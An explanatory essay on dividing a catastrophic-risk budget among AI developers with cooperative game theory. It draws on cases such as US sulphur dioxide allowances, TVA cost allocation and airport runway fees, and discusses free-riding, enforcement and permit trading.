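A regulator can divide the budget on more than one basis. In *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, O'Neill criticises the common view that rights cannot really conflict and that, when two seem to, one must be a mistake. O'Neill's objection is that this view leads to extreme outcomes that leave some parties out. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise that gives everyone a fixed minimum, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and divides the rest in proportion to the unmet claims. With a minimum of 5 points, the three developers have 15 points left to divide and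 unmet claims of 13, 29 and 33. Including the minimum, their shares are 7.6, 10.8 and 11.6. English football's Premier League divides its broadcasting revenue in a similar way, with an equal payment to every club and further payments for success.

The regulator can also take past treatment into account. *Historical claims problems* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) adds each party's earlier shortfalls to its present claim. If the regulator used the equal losses rule last year, A fell 18 points short of its claim and the others fell 21 short each. The adjusted claims are 36, 55 and 59, and a proportional division this year would give A 7.2 points instead of 6. This adjustment makes sense for water or research funding but is harder to justify for catastrophic risk, because being refused permission to endanger people last year is a poor reason for more permission this year.

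### How the United States divided sulphur dioxide allowances

Congress had to settle many of these questions in 1990, when it limited the sulphur dioxide that power plants emit, the main cause of acid rain. It created allowances, each of which permits one ton of emissions, and gave nearly all of them to power companies without charge. People expected them to be worth about $5 billion a year, according to Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*. (Schmalensee had taken part in the negotiations for the government.)

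The basic formula multiplied a plant's past activity by a standard rate:

allowances per year = average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 × standard emission rate ÷ 2,000

Fuel use is measured in millions of British thermal units (Btu), a unit of heat, and the emission rate is in pounds per million Btu. Dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. From 1995 to 1999 the programme covered mainly the 261 dirtiest generating units, at a rate of 2.5 pounds. From 2000 it covered nearly all units that burned fossil fuels, at 1.2 pounds, which had been the limit for new coal plants since 1971. Because the baseline years were already over, no company could increase its allocation by burning more fuel.

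Under the U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements*, cleaner coal plants, which emitted between 0.6 and 1.2 pounds per unit of fuel, had a separate formula that gave them allowances for their own rate plus 20%. For example, a plant that burned 10 million units of fuel a year at 4 pounds per unit would have emitted 20,000 tons, and one that burned the same amount at 1 pound per unit would have emitted 5,000. Each would have received 6,000 allowances before later adjustments. Dividing the same 12,000 allowances in proportion to emissions would have given the dirtier plant 9,600 and the cleaner one 2,400.

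The national figures show the same pattern. In this comparison, based on Joskow and Schmalensee's data, the simple formula gives each plant the lower of its own rate and 1.2 pounds, then scales all the shares to fit the total:

| Existing units, by emissions per million Btu | Baseline emissions (million tons) | Equal percentage cut | Simple formula | Actual allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty (1.2 pounds or more) | 13.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
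| Moderate (0.6 to 1.2) | 2.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Clean (below 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Clean units received more than twice what they had been emitting. Joskow and Schmalensee found that "We're already clean, don't pick on us!" was a more effective argument than equal sacrifice. They had expected Congress to compensate the states with the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose. They also estimated that, without trade between states, an equal percentage cut would have cost about 30% more than the cheapest possible division, compared with 5% to 10% more for the actual allocation.

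The final law was much more complicated than the formula. It contained about 30 provisions for the years from 2000, some written so narrowly that they effectively singled out specific beneficiaries. One applied to small, dirty units that had opened by 1965, belonged to a system of a certain size and served fewer than 78,000 customers. It covered two units, both in Springfield, Missouri. California received about three times the average of three benchmark formulas, and West Virginia received 18% less than that average.

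Congress also set aside 3.5 million allowances to encourage companies to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Companies could often comply by switching to low-sulphur coal, but that would have hurt the mines that produced high-sulphur coal. The bonus therefore protected those mines as well as rewarding clean-up work. AI companies could similarly lobby for credit for their preferred safeguards.

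These exceptions did not raise the total, because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to scale the allocations down to a fixed amount after applying almost all the other rules. This cut the yearly total by 9.6%, from 10.1 million tons to 9.1 million, when most of those involved had expected less than 5%. An AI regulator would need a similar provision, since each exception may look small to the people negotiating it. Even with this bargaining, the EPA programme performed well, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), although the paper credits much of the programme's low cost to the earlier deregulation of railways.

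### Carbon budgets

Nobody has imposed a comparable division on the world's remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own targets. *The global carbon budget* (Gimenez-Gomez, Teixido-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) proposed treating the budget for 2000 to 2050 as a claims problem in which each country claims the largest emission rights it can.

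People disagree about the size of the carbon budget because it depends on the temperature limit and on how much risk of exceeding that limit they accept. According to an expert comment published by the Science Media Centre, the budget remaining from the start of 2024 was 275 billion tons for a limit of 1.5°C (about seven years of emissions) and 1,150 billion tons for 2°C (about 28 years).

The starting date also matters, because warming depends on cumulative emissions and countries that industrialised early used up part of the capacity long ago. A budget that starts in 2000 does not count that use against anyone. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest using countries' declared plans as claims and giving each country a minimum before dividing the rest proportionally. The minimum would help countries that emit little, but a country that plans to emit more would still receive more of the rest.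 Basing AI developers' claims on their plans for growth would raise the same problem.

### What newcomers receive

Suppose a fourth developer, D, wants to enter with a claim of 10 points. Its products don't interact with anyone else's, and the budget stays at 30.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5.4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 3 |
| Equal awards | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Equal losses | 0 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
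| Talmud | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 5 |

No existing developer gains from D's arrival under any of the rules, a property that Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues call population monotonicity. But D gets anything from nothing to an equal share, depending on the rule. The 3 points the regulator held back for newcomers in an earlier example would cover D's proportional share without any cut for the others, but not its share under the equal awards or Talmud rules.

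The table assumes that D has a claim. If claims are based on current risk, a company that has not started operating has a claim of zero and gets nothing under any rule. Basing claims on past investment or completed safety work also favours existing companies. Only equal standing and public benefit give a newcomer a claim from the start.

Congress set stricter limits on allowances for newer power plants. Units that opened between October 1990 and the end of 1995 generally received allowances at no more than 0.3 pounds per million Btu, a quarter of the standard rate. Those that opened later received none and had to buy them, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet*. Independent power producers worried that established companies would refuse to sell, so EPA held back 2.8% of each unit's allowances for a yearly auction.

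It was reasonable to expect new plants to be cleaner, because their owners could design them that way. A new AI developer may have better methods than its rivals, but it may also have less experience and a smaller safety team. If newcomers receive no share, the budget protects the market position of the companies that created the existing risk. A small minimum share for any newcomer that meets the safety standard seems fairer. The regulator would need to treat units under common control as one party, so that a company cannot collect the minimum share more than once.

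### Why shares of risk are not operating limits

A power company with 6,000 allowances knows how to use them, because its equipment measures emissions continuously and it must hold one allowance for each ton at the end of the year. Tons are also nearly additive, since one plant's emissions do not increase another's. Where the pollution lands does matter, so a plant must stay within the limits that protect public health however many allowances it holds. A company that emits more than its allowances cover pays a penalty and loses some of the following year's allowances.

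Catastrophic AI risk can't be metered, and it doesn't add up across developers. A developer also can't make up for a catastrophe by taking less risk the following year. A therefore can't work out from an award of 6 points how many customers it may serve.

The obvious way to turn a 90-point risk into a 30-point one is to cut everyone's activity to a third. The activity formula from the previous section shows why this gives the wrong answer. If every developer operates at a fraction t of its present level, the joint risk is 60t + 24t² + 6t³. At one third, this is:

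20 + 2.7 + 0.2 = 22.9 points

If all three developers cut their activity to a third, they would leave 7.1 points of the budget unused. The risk each creates alone falls to a third, but the risk from the interaction between any two falls to a ninth, because both have cut their activity, and the risk from the interaction among all three falls to a twenty-seventh. They would use the whole budget if each operated at about 42% of its present level.

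Even 42% for everyone does not match the shares under any of the four rules. At that level, the attributed risks are about 5.4 points for A, 10.7 for B and 13.9 for C, so C would exceed its proportional share of 12.7 while the others had room to spare. To find the right levels, the regulator has to solve for all three developers together. A's attributed risk, for example, is 10a + 6ab + 2abc, where a, b and c are the three activity levels. The results are:

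| Rule | A's activity | B's activity | C's activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 46% | 45% | 38% |
| Equal awards | 80% | 37% | 30% |
| Equal losses | 0% | 56% | 51% |
| Talmud | 71% | 39% | 32% |

Each combination creates 30 points of risk. But each developer's limit keeps it within its share only if the others keep to their limits. With a share of 6 points, A could operate at 60% if B and C stopped, but only at 33% if they continued at full activity. If A operated at 46% and the others failed to cut back, A's attributed risk would be 8.3 points, exceeding its share because of their conduct. It therefore seems better for the regulator to set limits on activity and use the points only to calculate them. The regulator would have to recalculate the limits whenever a developer entered, left or changed its safeguards.

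When risks overlap, proportional cuts make the opposite error and leave too much risk. In the earlier example of three similar models, the joint risk was 36 points. Under the same assumptions about activity, reducing all activity to a fraction t of its present level gives a joint risk of 60t − 30t² + 6t³. Suppose the budget is 12 points, a third of the present risk. Cutting all activity to a third would leave 16.9 points, because attackers who lose access to one model can often still use another. To meet the budget, the developers would have to cut their activity to about 22% of its present level.

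Both calculations assume that a developer's own risk falls in proportion to its activity, which may be false. If most of A's 10 points come from the chance that someone steals its tool, serving half as many customers would barely reduce them. To stay within its share, A would then need better security rather than fewer customers.

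## Checking that no party or group gains by leaving

Limits on activity hold the joint risk to 30 points only while all three developers accept them. Suppose membership is voluntary and members pay a fee for each point of risk attributed to them. A developer will object if its share is larger than the risk it would create alone, and two developers will object if their combined share is larger than the risk they would create as a pair. A division is in the core if it adds up to the full joint risk and gives no developer or group this reason to object.

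### Testing the two examples

In the example of three similar models, the risk is 20 points when one developer operates, 30 when two do and 36 when all three do. Equal shares of 12 are in the core, because 12 is less than 20 and a pair's combined 24 is less than 30. Shares of 20, 10 and 6 are also in the core, although the first developer is then assigned all the risk it would create alone. The core rules out some divisions but usually leaves many to choose from.

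The requirement that no group gains by leaving also sets a minimum share for each developer. If one developer had a share of 5 points, the other two would have 31 between them, more than the 30 they would create as a pair. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, shows that whenever the shares add up to the total, no group pays more than it would alone if and only if every group pays at least what it adds. Checking that no group would gain by leaving therefore also checks that no group is subsidised by the others.

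The original three-developer example has no such division. A, B and C would accept at most 10, 20 and 30 points, a total of 60, but the joint risk is 90. The core is therefore empty, and any formula that assigns the other 30 points gives someone a reason to object.

### When a stable division exists

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1971 that the core contains at least one division if each party adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one. The three similar models meet this condition, since the first adds 20 points, the second 10 and the third 6. The Shapley value is then also in the core, so a regulator dealing with overlapping risks can use it without separately testing whether any party or group gains by leaving.

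Even if every group creates less risk together than its members would separately, there may be no way to divide the risk so that no group gains by leaving. To adapt an example from Young, suppose one developer creates 6 points, any two create 7, and all three create 11. No pair would accept more than 7 points. The three pairs' limits add up to 21 but count each developer twice, so together the three would accept at most 10.5 points, which is less than the 11 they create. The core is empty because the third developer adds 4 points when the second added only 1.

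Olga Bondareva and Shapley found the exact condition for the core to be empty, which the lecture notes *Cooperative Games* explain in terms of time. Suppose each developer divides one unit of time among the groups it belongs to, and each group's risk counts in proportion to the time the group is active. In the last example, three pairs that are each active half the time create 3 × ½ × 7 = 10.5 points of risk. The core is empty exactly when some such division of time gives a total below the joint risk.

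Stability is easier to guarantee in insurance pools than among AI developers. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026), in *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, prove that a pool of financial risks always has a stable division if its members dislike risk and can pay one another. Such a pool redistributes losses that its members already face, so at worst each member keeps its own, whereas an AI developer that joins a market can create new risk. Even in insurance, a newcomer can make the pool as a whole better off but an existing member worse off, and neither the Shapley value nor the nucleolus generally prevents this.

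### The nucleolus

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, picks a single division whether or not the core is empty. Call the amount by which a group's share exceeds its standalone risk its complaint. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. For the three similar models it gives 12 points each. For A, B and C it gives 17.5, 35 and 37.5, close to the Shapley shares of 18, 34 and 38:

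| Group | Risk by itself | Shapley share | Complaint | Nucleolus share | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | 8 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| B | 20 | 34 | 14 | 35 | 15 |
| C | 30 | 38 | 8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| A and B | 42 | 52 | 10 | 52.5 | 10.5 |
| A and C | 40 | 56 | 16 | 55 | 15 |
| B and C | 62 | 72 | 10 | 72.5 | 10.5 |

If B operated separately from A and C, the two sides would create a total of 60 points of risk. Their shares have to add up to 90, so their complaints always add up to 30, and the best a regulator can do is to split these equally, at 15 each. To make up for this, the regulator would need to offer each side a benefit worth at least 15 points.

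Young's main argument for the nucleolus is that it is consistent. If two developers pool their shares and divide the total again by the same method, each gets the same amount as before, so no subgroup has a reason to renegotiate. The Talmud rule has the same property, and Aumann and Maschler showed that it gives the nucleolus of a claims problem.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's dams

In the 1930s the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency, built dams that served navigation, flood control and electric power. Congress required the agency to decide how much of the cost to charge to each purpose. In a 1942 study of TVA, J. S. Ransmeier proposed that no purpose should be charged more than a separate project for it would cost, and that no two purposes should together be charged more than a project serving both would cost. These are the conditions for the core, which game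 theorists developed only in the 1950s.

Young gives TVA's cost estimates. Separate systems would have cost $163.5 million for navigation, $140.8 million for flood control and $250.1 million for power, a total of $554.4 million. Systems for two purposes would have cost $301.6 million without power, $378.8 million without flood control and $367.4 million without navigation. One system for all three cost $412.6 million. Three methods divide that amount as follows:

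| Method ($ million, rounded) | Navigation | Flood control | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 117.8 | 100.8 | 194.0 |
| Nucleolus | 116.2 | 93.5 | 202.8 |
| Separable costs, remaining benefits | 117.5 | 99.2 | 196.0 |

The last method, which later became the standard one for reservoirs, first charges each purpose the cost of adding it to a system that already serves the other two. It then divides the remaining cost in proportion to the difference between that charge and the cost of a separate system for that purpose. Young, citing Heaney and Straffin's *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1981), points out that this divides the savings in proportion to how much each purpose adds to them.

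All three results are well inside the core because the joint system saved so much. The choice of method matters more when savings are small. If the joint system had cost $515 million, navigation and power would together have paid $380.1 million under the Shapley value, $1.3 million more than a system for those two alone would have cost. The other two methods' results would still have been in the core.

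TVA said it relied on judgment and no single formula, but according to Ransmeier it used a forerunner of the separable-costs method and rounded the results. There were seven allocation reports, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*. By the last one, the agency had 16 multipurpose dams. It calculated shares of the joint costs of 30.16% for navigation, 29.53% for flood control and 40.31% for power, and charged them 30%, 30% and 40%.

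The rounding mattered little because a large part of the spending clearly belonged to one purpose. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) noted that, for the first three dams, even a large change in the division of common costs had a much smaller effect on the totals. For the 16 dams, raising power's share of the joint costs from 40% to 50% would have raised its share of all costs only from 47% to 54%. A risk regulator could likewise narrow the dispute by first getting agreement on the risk each developer creates alone, which accounts for 60 of the 90 points in the example.

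But TVA never had to persuade anyone to stay. Under the law, *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*, its board made the allocation and the president approved it. Navigation and flood control were headings in one agency's accounts, so the core was a test of fairness. The case is weak evidence of whether independent parties would have accepted the result.

### Birmingham airport's runway

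An airport has to build its runway for the largest aircraft that uses it. Littlechild and Thompson (1977), in *Aircraft Landing Fees*, treated the aircraft as members of a club that shares this cost, and calculated what each should have paid at Birmingham, England, in 1968–69. Young reproduces the figures for eleven types of aircraft, including these four:

| Aircraft | Landings | Yearly cost of a runway for this type | Shapley charge per landing |
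|---|---|---|---|
| Fokker Friendship | 42 | £65,899 | £4.86 |
| Viscount | 9,555 | £76,725 | £5.66 |
| Trident | 288 | £95,200 | £10.30 |
| Boeing 707 | 22 | £117,676 | £162.24 |

All 13,572 landings share the cost of the smallest runway equally, at £4.86 each. Every aircraft except the Fokkers then shares the extra cost of a runway long enough for a Viscount, and so on up to the Boeing 707s, which alone pay for the last extension. Airport economists had proposed this rule before Littlechild and Owen proved, in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, that it gives the Shapley value.

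A flat fee would have been simpler but failed the core test. At £8.67 per landing, the Fokkers and Viscounts would have paid about £83,200 a year, more than the £76,725 cost of a runway for them alone. Under the Shapley charges they pay about £54,300.

The charges were calculated and do not come from Birmingham's bills to its airlines. Oxera's *Pricing signals at airports* (2005) notes that many airports charge by the aircraft's weight and that such fees do not necessarily reflect the cost an aircraft adds.

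Catastrophic risk would work like the cost of a shared runway if attackers always used the most dangerous model available. If A, B and C created 10, 20 and 30 points of risk on their own, their joint risk would then be 30 points. Their shares would be 3.3, 8.3 and 18.3 points, and nobody would have a reason to object.

### Water for southern Sweden

Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) compared seven methods of dividing costs in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, using a real case. Eighteen municipalities in the Skåne region could build a joint water supply or make their own arrangements. Eighteen municipalities can form 262,143 groups, too many to estimate a cost for each, so the researchers combined neighbours into six units and estimated the cheapest supply for every group of units. Separate systems would have cost 108.61 million Swedish kronor and a joint one 83.82 million.

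Two comparisons show most of the differences between the methods. One is the charge to the unit that contains Malmö, the region's largest city, and the other is the combined charge to three adjacent units around Helsingborg, Kävlinge and Lund:

| Method (million kronor) | Malmö's unit | Three adjacent units |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost without the others** | **20.81** | **27.26** |
| By population | 34.22 | 32.41 |
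| By demand for water | 28.48 | 30.18 |
| Separable costs, remaining benefits | 16.66 | 29.80 |
| Shapley value | 16.94 | 27.69 |
| Nucleolus | 18.32 | 25.67 |
| Proportional nucleolus | 18.82 | 24.65 |

Charging by population would make Malmö's unit pay 64% more than its own system would cost. The Shapley value is outside the core by only 0.43 million. The nucleolus and its variants are in the core, as they always are when the core is not empty.

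A different weakness of the nucleolus is that it can lower one party's charge when the total cost rises. If the joint project ran 4 million kronor over budget, the charge to Kävlinge's unit would fall from 5.00 million to 4.51 million, while everyone else would pay more. The separable-costs method has the same fault. The proportional nucleolus adjusts complaints to the size of each group's savings. It avoids the problem by dividing an overrun in proportion to what each party saves.

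Young proved that with five or more parties, any method that always stays in the core will sometimes lower a party's charge when the cost of a group it belongs to rises. Under a risk budget, a developer could therefore make its products more dangerous in combination with others' and be assigned a smaller share of the total risk. The Shapley value never lowers a party's charge in this way, but it can fall outside the core. A regulator that can compel membership should therefore prefer the Shapley value, while staying in the core matters more in a voluntary scheme.

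The municipalities that planned the region's long-term supply chose to divide the costs by population, the method that did worst in the comparison. Young and colleagues were not surprised, because everyone could check the population figures, while forecasts of demand were unreliable. The comparison used a system designed for the 1970s, so it does not prove that Malmö overpaid in the real scheme. But the population rule did come into question after costs rose and demand grew more slowly than expected.

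### A developer that leaves keeps operating

The core test works for water because a town that leaves can build its own wells, and its neighbours can carry on without it. But if B leaves a risk-sharing scheme, A, B and C still share the same world, so nobody faces only the 20 points of risk that B creates alone.

The result depends on what the others do next. Under the proportional rule, A, B and C operate at 46%, 45% and 38% of their present levels, and their joint risk is 30 points. If B leaves and returns to full activity, the activity formula gives:

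| Response of A and C | Joint risk (points) |
|---|---|
| Both stop, as the core test assumes | 20 |
| Both cut to about 15% of their present activity | 30 |
| Both keep to their existing limits | 47 |
| Both return to full activity | 90 |

In 1963 Robert Thrall and William Lucas proposed a way to describe such situations, now known as games with externalities. Their partition function gives each group a separate number for every possible arrangement of the other parties, instead of a single number. For example, B's result can differ depending on whether A and C cooperate or act separately. This makes the theory more realistic, but a regulator has to estimate more situations that haven't been observed. In a chapter of Young's book, Martin Shubik suggests using the partition function to calculate an upper and a lower value for each group, which would at least show how much the answer depends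 on the others' response.

In their 1990s work on pollution, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that if a group of countries leaves an agreement, the remaining countries stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. In their model, some division of the costs then makes every group prefer to stay, provided countries can pay one another. This assumption probably corresponds to the last row of the table, in which B's departure returns the joint risk to 90 points.

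Risk also differs from water in that a town pays for its own pipes, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who do not own or run the company. Developers may therefore stay even if the core is empty, or leave even if the division is in the core, because their decisions also depend on what they give up under the limits and how much of the danger they bear themselves.

### Why members may prefer to free-ride

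In Scott Barrett's 1994 model of environmental treaties, an agreement can survive without anyone to enforce it only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A small example with ten identical developers shows how restrictive these conditions are.

Suppose each of ten developers can make its products safer for $50 million a year. Each developer that does so reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by $20 million for each of the ten, including itself. No developer would do this alone, because it would spend $50 million and get back $20 million. If all ten do it, each gains 10 × 20 − 50 = $150 million. But a developer that leaves while the other nine continue gains 9 × 20 = $180 million, because it saves $50 million and loses only the $20 million benefit of its own precautions.

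| Members | Net gain per member | Gain for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 million | $180 million |
| 5 | $50 million | $80 million |
| 4 | $30 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $10 million | 0 |

Members keep leaving until only three remain. If one of those left, the other two would each spend $50 million on precautions and get back only $40 million, so they would stop as well and the leaver would gain nothing. The agreement is therefore stable with three members. Its total gain is $450 million, most of which goes to the seven outsiders, compared with $1.5 billion if everyone took part.

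If each developer's precautions are worth only $6 million to each of the ten, the stable agreement has nine members, because if one left, the remaining eight would no longer find it worthwhile. But even full participation would be worth only $100 million in total. This illustrates Barrett's conclusion that treaties of this kind have many members mainly when there is little to gain from them. A long list of signatories to an AI agreement would therefore be weak evidence that it had reduced much risk.

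Under Chander and Tulkens's assumption, all ten developers would stay, because a leaver would cause the whole agreement to collapse, losing $150 million and gaining nothing in return. The two models differ on whether that threat is believable. After one developer leaves, the other nine still gain $130 million each by continuing, and the leaver knows they would have to give that up to punish it.

Information about other firms' precautions can make free-riding easier. In their model of firms that pass security risks to one another, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan find that every firm has an incentive to cooperate if firms outside an agreement cannot observe what the others spend on security. When costs and precautions are public, there may be no stable way to share the cost, because a firm can see that its partners are protecting themselves and benefit without paying. A risk budget needs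 reports and audits, which could make free-riding easier by revealing this information. Giving detailed findings to the regulator and only the totals to competitors might reduce the problem.

The paper also looks for arrangements that need only separate contracts between direct partners. When firms have equal costs, its version works if the network has no dense clusters of connected firms, but can fail otherwise. Leading AI developers that share suppliers, customers and cloud services may well form such a cluster. If they do, two-company contracts would be a poor substitute for a common agreement.

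### What could hold members in

In the example, a developer gains $30 million a year by leaving, no matter how many others stay, as long as those others continue the agreement. A penalty larger than that gain would keep all ten developers in. The real gain could be far higher, because a developer that escapes its limits may also take customers from those that remain.

**Market access.** Governments could allow only members to sell in their countries. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined. The penalty grows as more countries take part, which helps offset the growing temptation to free-ride, but it is weak at the start, when there are few members. It would also do little to a developer that uses its most dangerous models internally and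 sells nothing made with them.

Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so their governments could require buyers to be members. This would limit a developer's internal use of AI as well as its sales. However, a developer that leaves would keep the chips it already owns, and it could stockpile more beforehand. The threat of losing supply would be stronger if chips needed regular maintenance or authorisation from a supplier. Over time, the requirement would also give outsiders a reason to develop their own chips.

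A country could make non-members liable for all the harm they cause, without victims having to prove negligence. Suppose a developer gains $30 million a year by leaving and has a 0.1% chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage. Full liability would cost it an expected $100 million a year, more than enough to keep it in. But if the company is worth only $20 billion, that is the most it can lose, so the expected cost falls to $20 million a year and leaving becomes profitable. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the damage the company can't pay for, if insurers were willing to offer such large policies.

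Members could discourage a party from leaving by relaxing their own limits if it does. Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors' conduct already resemble this. A partial response could be enough. If two members suspended their precautions for as long as the leaver stayed out, the leaver would gain $140 million instead of $180 million, which is less than the $150 million it gained as a member. This threat is much more credible than a threat to abandon the whole agreement.

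Dropping precautions to punish a developer that leaves is still a bad way to enforce a risk budget, because three developers would then operate without precautions instead of one, and the public would bear most of the added danger. The remaining members would do better to withhold benefits such as shared computing facilities or early access to their products. They should probably keep sharing warnings about attacks and dangerous faults with the developer that left, since an ill-informed outsider is a risk to everyone.

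A minimum membership clause encourages developers to join. If the agreement takes effect only when all ten developers have signed, refusing would cost each of them $150 million. But one developer that doesn't want any limits could then block them for all ten. The clause also doesn't discourage members from leaving later, unless the agreement lapses automatically when one does.

### Developers in a country that has not joined

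A national regulator can compel companies within its territory, so they can leave only by moving abroad. It cannot compel a developer that was always abroad, and its limits on domestic companies may make that developer grow. Suppose risk abroad rises by one point for every five that the three domestic developers give up. Cutting their joint risk from 90 points to 30 would then add 12 points abroad, for a total of 42. To keep the total within a ceiling of 40, the regulator would have to cut the domestic budget to 27.5 points, even if it used its whole reserve for the foreign risk.

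Each such reduction makes membership less attractive and gives another developer a reason to move. When B left in the earlier example, A and C had to cut their activity to about 15% to keep the total at 30 points, so the strict ceiling put the whole burden on the developers that stayed. A regulator could set a floor in advance, below which it will not reduce members' budgets to make up for outsiders. Once budgets reached that floor, it would have to rely on diplomacy or trade measures.

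The absent country may also have different interests. Suppose its developer is one of the ten in the free-riding example but values each developer's precautions at only $5 million, perhaps because its government considers a catastrophe unlikely. Taking precautions would cost it $50 million and bring it $5 million in benefits, so it would need $45 million more to break even. The nine members each gain $20 million from its precautions and could each pay it $5 million. Each member would then be $15 million better off, and a slightly larger payment would leave the absent country better off too.

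Payments like these can save an agreement, but they also reward countries for holding out. Once one country has received $45 million for joining, the others have a reason to say that they too are unconcerned about catastrophes. Reserving a share of the budget for the absent country is cheaper, and it assures that country that it will still get a share if it joins late. The members would still need some way to check what the absent country's developers were doing. The United States had the same difficulty with Soviet missions to Mars.

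## Letting the parties trade their shares

Payments between members can also make a risk budget cheaper to meet. Suppose the regulator gives A, B and C ten risk permits each. A risk permit is a transferable right to use a stated part of the budget, here one point per year. The developers' attributed risks are 18, 34 and 38 points, so without trade A has to remove 8 points, B 24 and C 28.

Each point costs more to remove than the one before, because developers take the cheapest precautions first. Suppose removing the q-th point costs A $4q million a year and costs B and C $2q million each. If these costs rise smoothly, removing q points costs A a total of $2q² million a year, and B and C $q² million each.

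Without trade, A's last point costs $32 million and C's costs $56 million. If A removed one more point and C one fewer, A would spend $34 million more and C would save $55 million, while the total risk stayed at 30 points. Both gain if C buys a permit from A at any price between those two figures. Trade continues until the last point costs everyone the same. At a price of $p million, A removes p/4 points, and B and C remove p/2 each:

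p/4 + p/2 + p/2 = 60, so p = 48

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed without trade | 8 | 24 | 28 | 60 |
| Cost without trade ($ million) | 128 | 576 | 784 | 1,488 |
| Points removed with trade | 12 | 24 | 24 | 60 |
| Cost of removing them ($ million) | 288 | 576 | 576 | 1,440 |
| Paid for permits ($ million) | −192 | 0 | 192 | 0 |
| Net cost with trade ($ million) | 96 | 576 | 768 | 1,440 |

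A sells four permits to C for $192 million, or $48 million each. The trade leaves A $32 million better off and C $16 million better off. B has no reason to trade because its last point already costs $48 million, the same as a permit.

The regulator could order cuts of 12, 24 and 24 points directly, but only if it knew every developer's costs. With trade, the developers reach the same cuts from any initial division of the 30 permits, and the division affects only who pays whom.

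This result requires developers to know what each of their precautions costs and how much risk it removes. It also requires a competitive market, in which nobody can set the price. Finally, moving a point from A to C must leave the joint risk unchanged.

### Why points do not always exchange one for one

Interactions between developers break the last of these assumptions. Suppose the regulator tests each developer alone, which is the easiest way to measure risk, and issues 30 permits for standalone risk. Under the activity formula from the earlier sections, the joint risk depends on who holds them:

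| A's permits | B's permits | C's permits | Joint risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 34 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 42 |

If each developer starts with ten permits and C sells all of its ten to B, the joint risk rises from 39 points to 42, even though everyone has obeyed the rules. To be sure of staying within 30 points whatever the developers traded, the regulator could issue only 22.5 permits, which would leave up to 7.5 points of the budget unused.

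Permits for attributed risk avoid this problem, because Shapley shares always add up to the joint risk. But a trade then changes the shares of developers that took no part in it. When A sells four permits to C, A's activity falls from 80% of its present level to 47% and C's rises from 30% to 43%. B now has less of A's tool to combine with its agents, so it can increase its activity from 37% to 39% with the same ten permits. If A later bought the four permits back and returned to 80%, B, still at 39%, would have 10.5 points of attributed risk, which is over its limit.

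The regulator could respond by setting exchange rates for permits. When each developer holds ten permits for standalone risk, one more point of it adds about 1.7 points to the joint risk if A creates it, 1.9 if B does and 1.3 if C does. To keep the joint risk constant, C should therefore receive about 1.3 permits for each one A gives up, and B should receive about 0.7 for each one C gives up. These rates are accurate only for small trades. If A sold all ten permits at the initial rate, the joint risk would end at 37.7 points instead of 39, so the regulator would have to recalculate the rates as trading went on.

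The regulator could also cap each party's holdings. In this example, capping B at ten permits would keep the joint risk at or below 39 points. With only a few developers, it seems simplest to require approval for each trade and estimate the joint risk before granting it. This would be too slow for a busy market, but three participants will not trade often.

### Charging for danger without capping it

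A regulator can put a price on risk without issuing permits. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed this for certain gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities and could start a pandemic if a modified pathogen escaped. The US government had paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and commissioned a review of its risks and benefits. The review produced tentative numbers for the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words, so nobody could calculate the net benefit.

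Under the proposal, an independent assessor would estimate each project's expected damage, and the funder would have to add that figure to the project's cost. The scientists who award grants would still judge which research was worth its price, but dangerous projects would no longer look cheaper than they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggested that governments raise research budgets to compensate, since the public already bears the cost of a pandemic. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) repeated the proposal in the journal article *Pricing externalities to balance public risks and benefits of research*.

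The 2016 paper describes two ways to set the price. The law could make laboratories liable for all the harm they cause, even without negligence, and require them to buy insurance against it. Insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the expected damage and collect that amount from the laboratory. The second method also works for harm that nobody can trace to a particular project, such as an attack by someone who used published results, but the estimates could become political.

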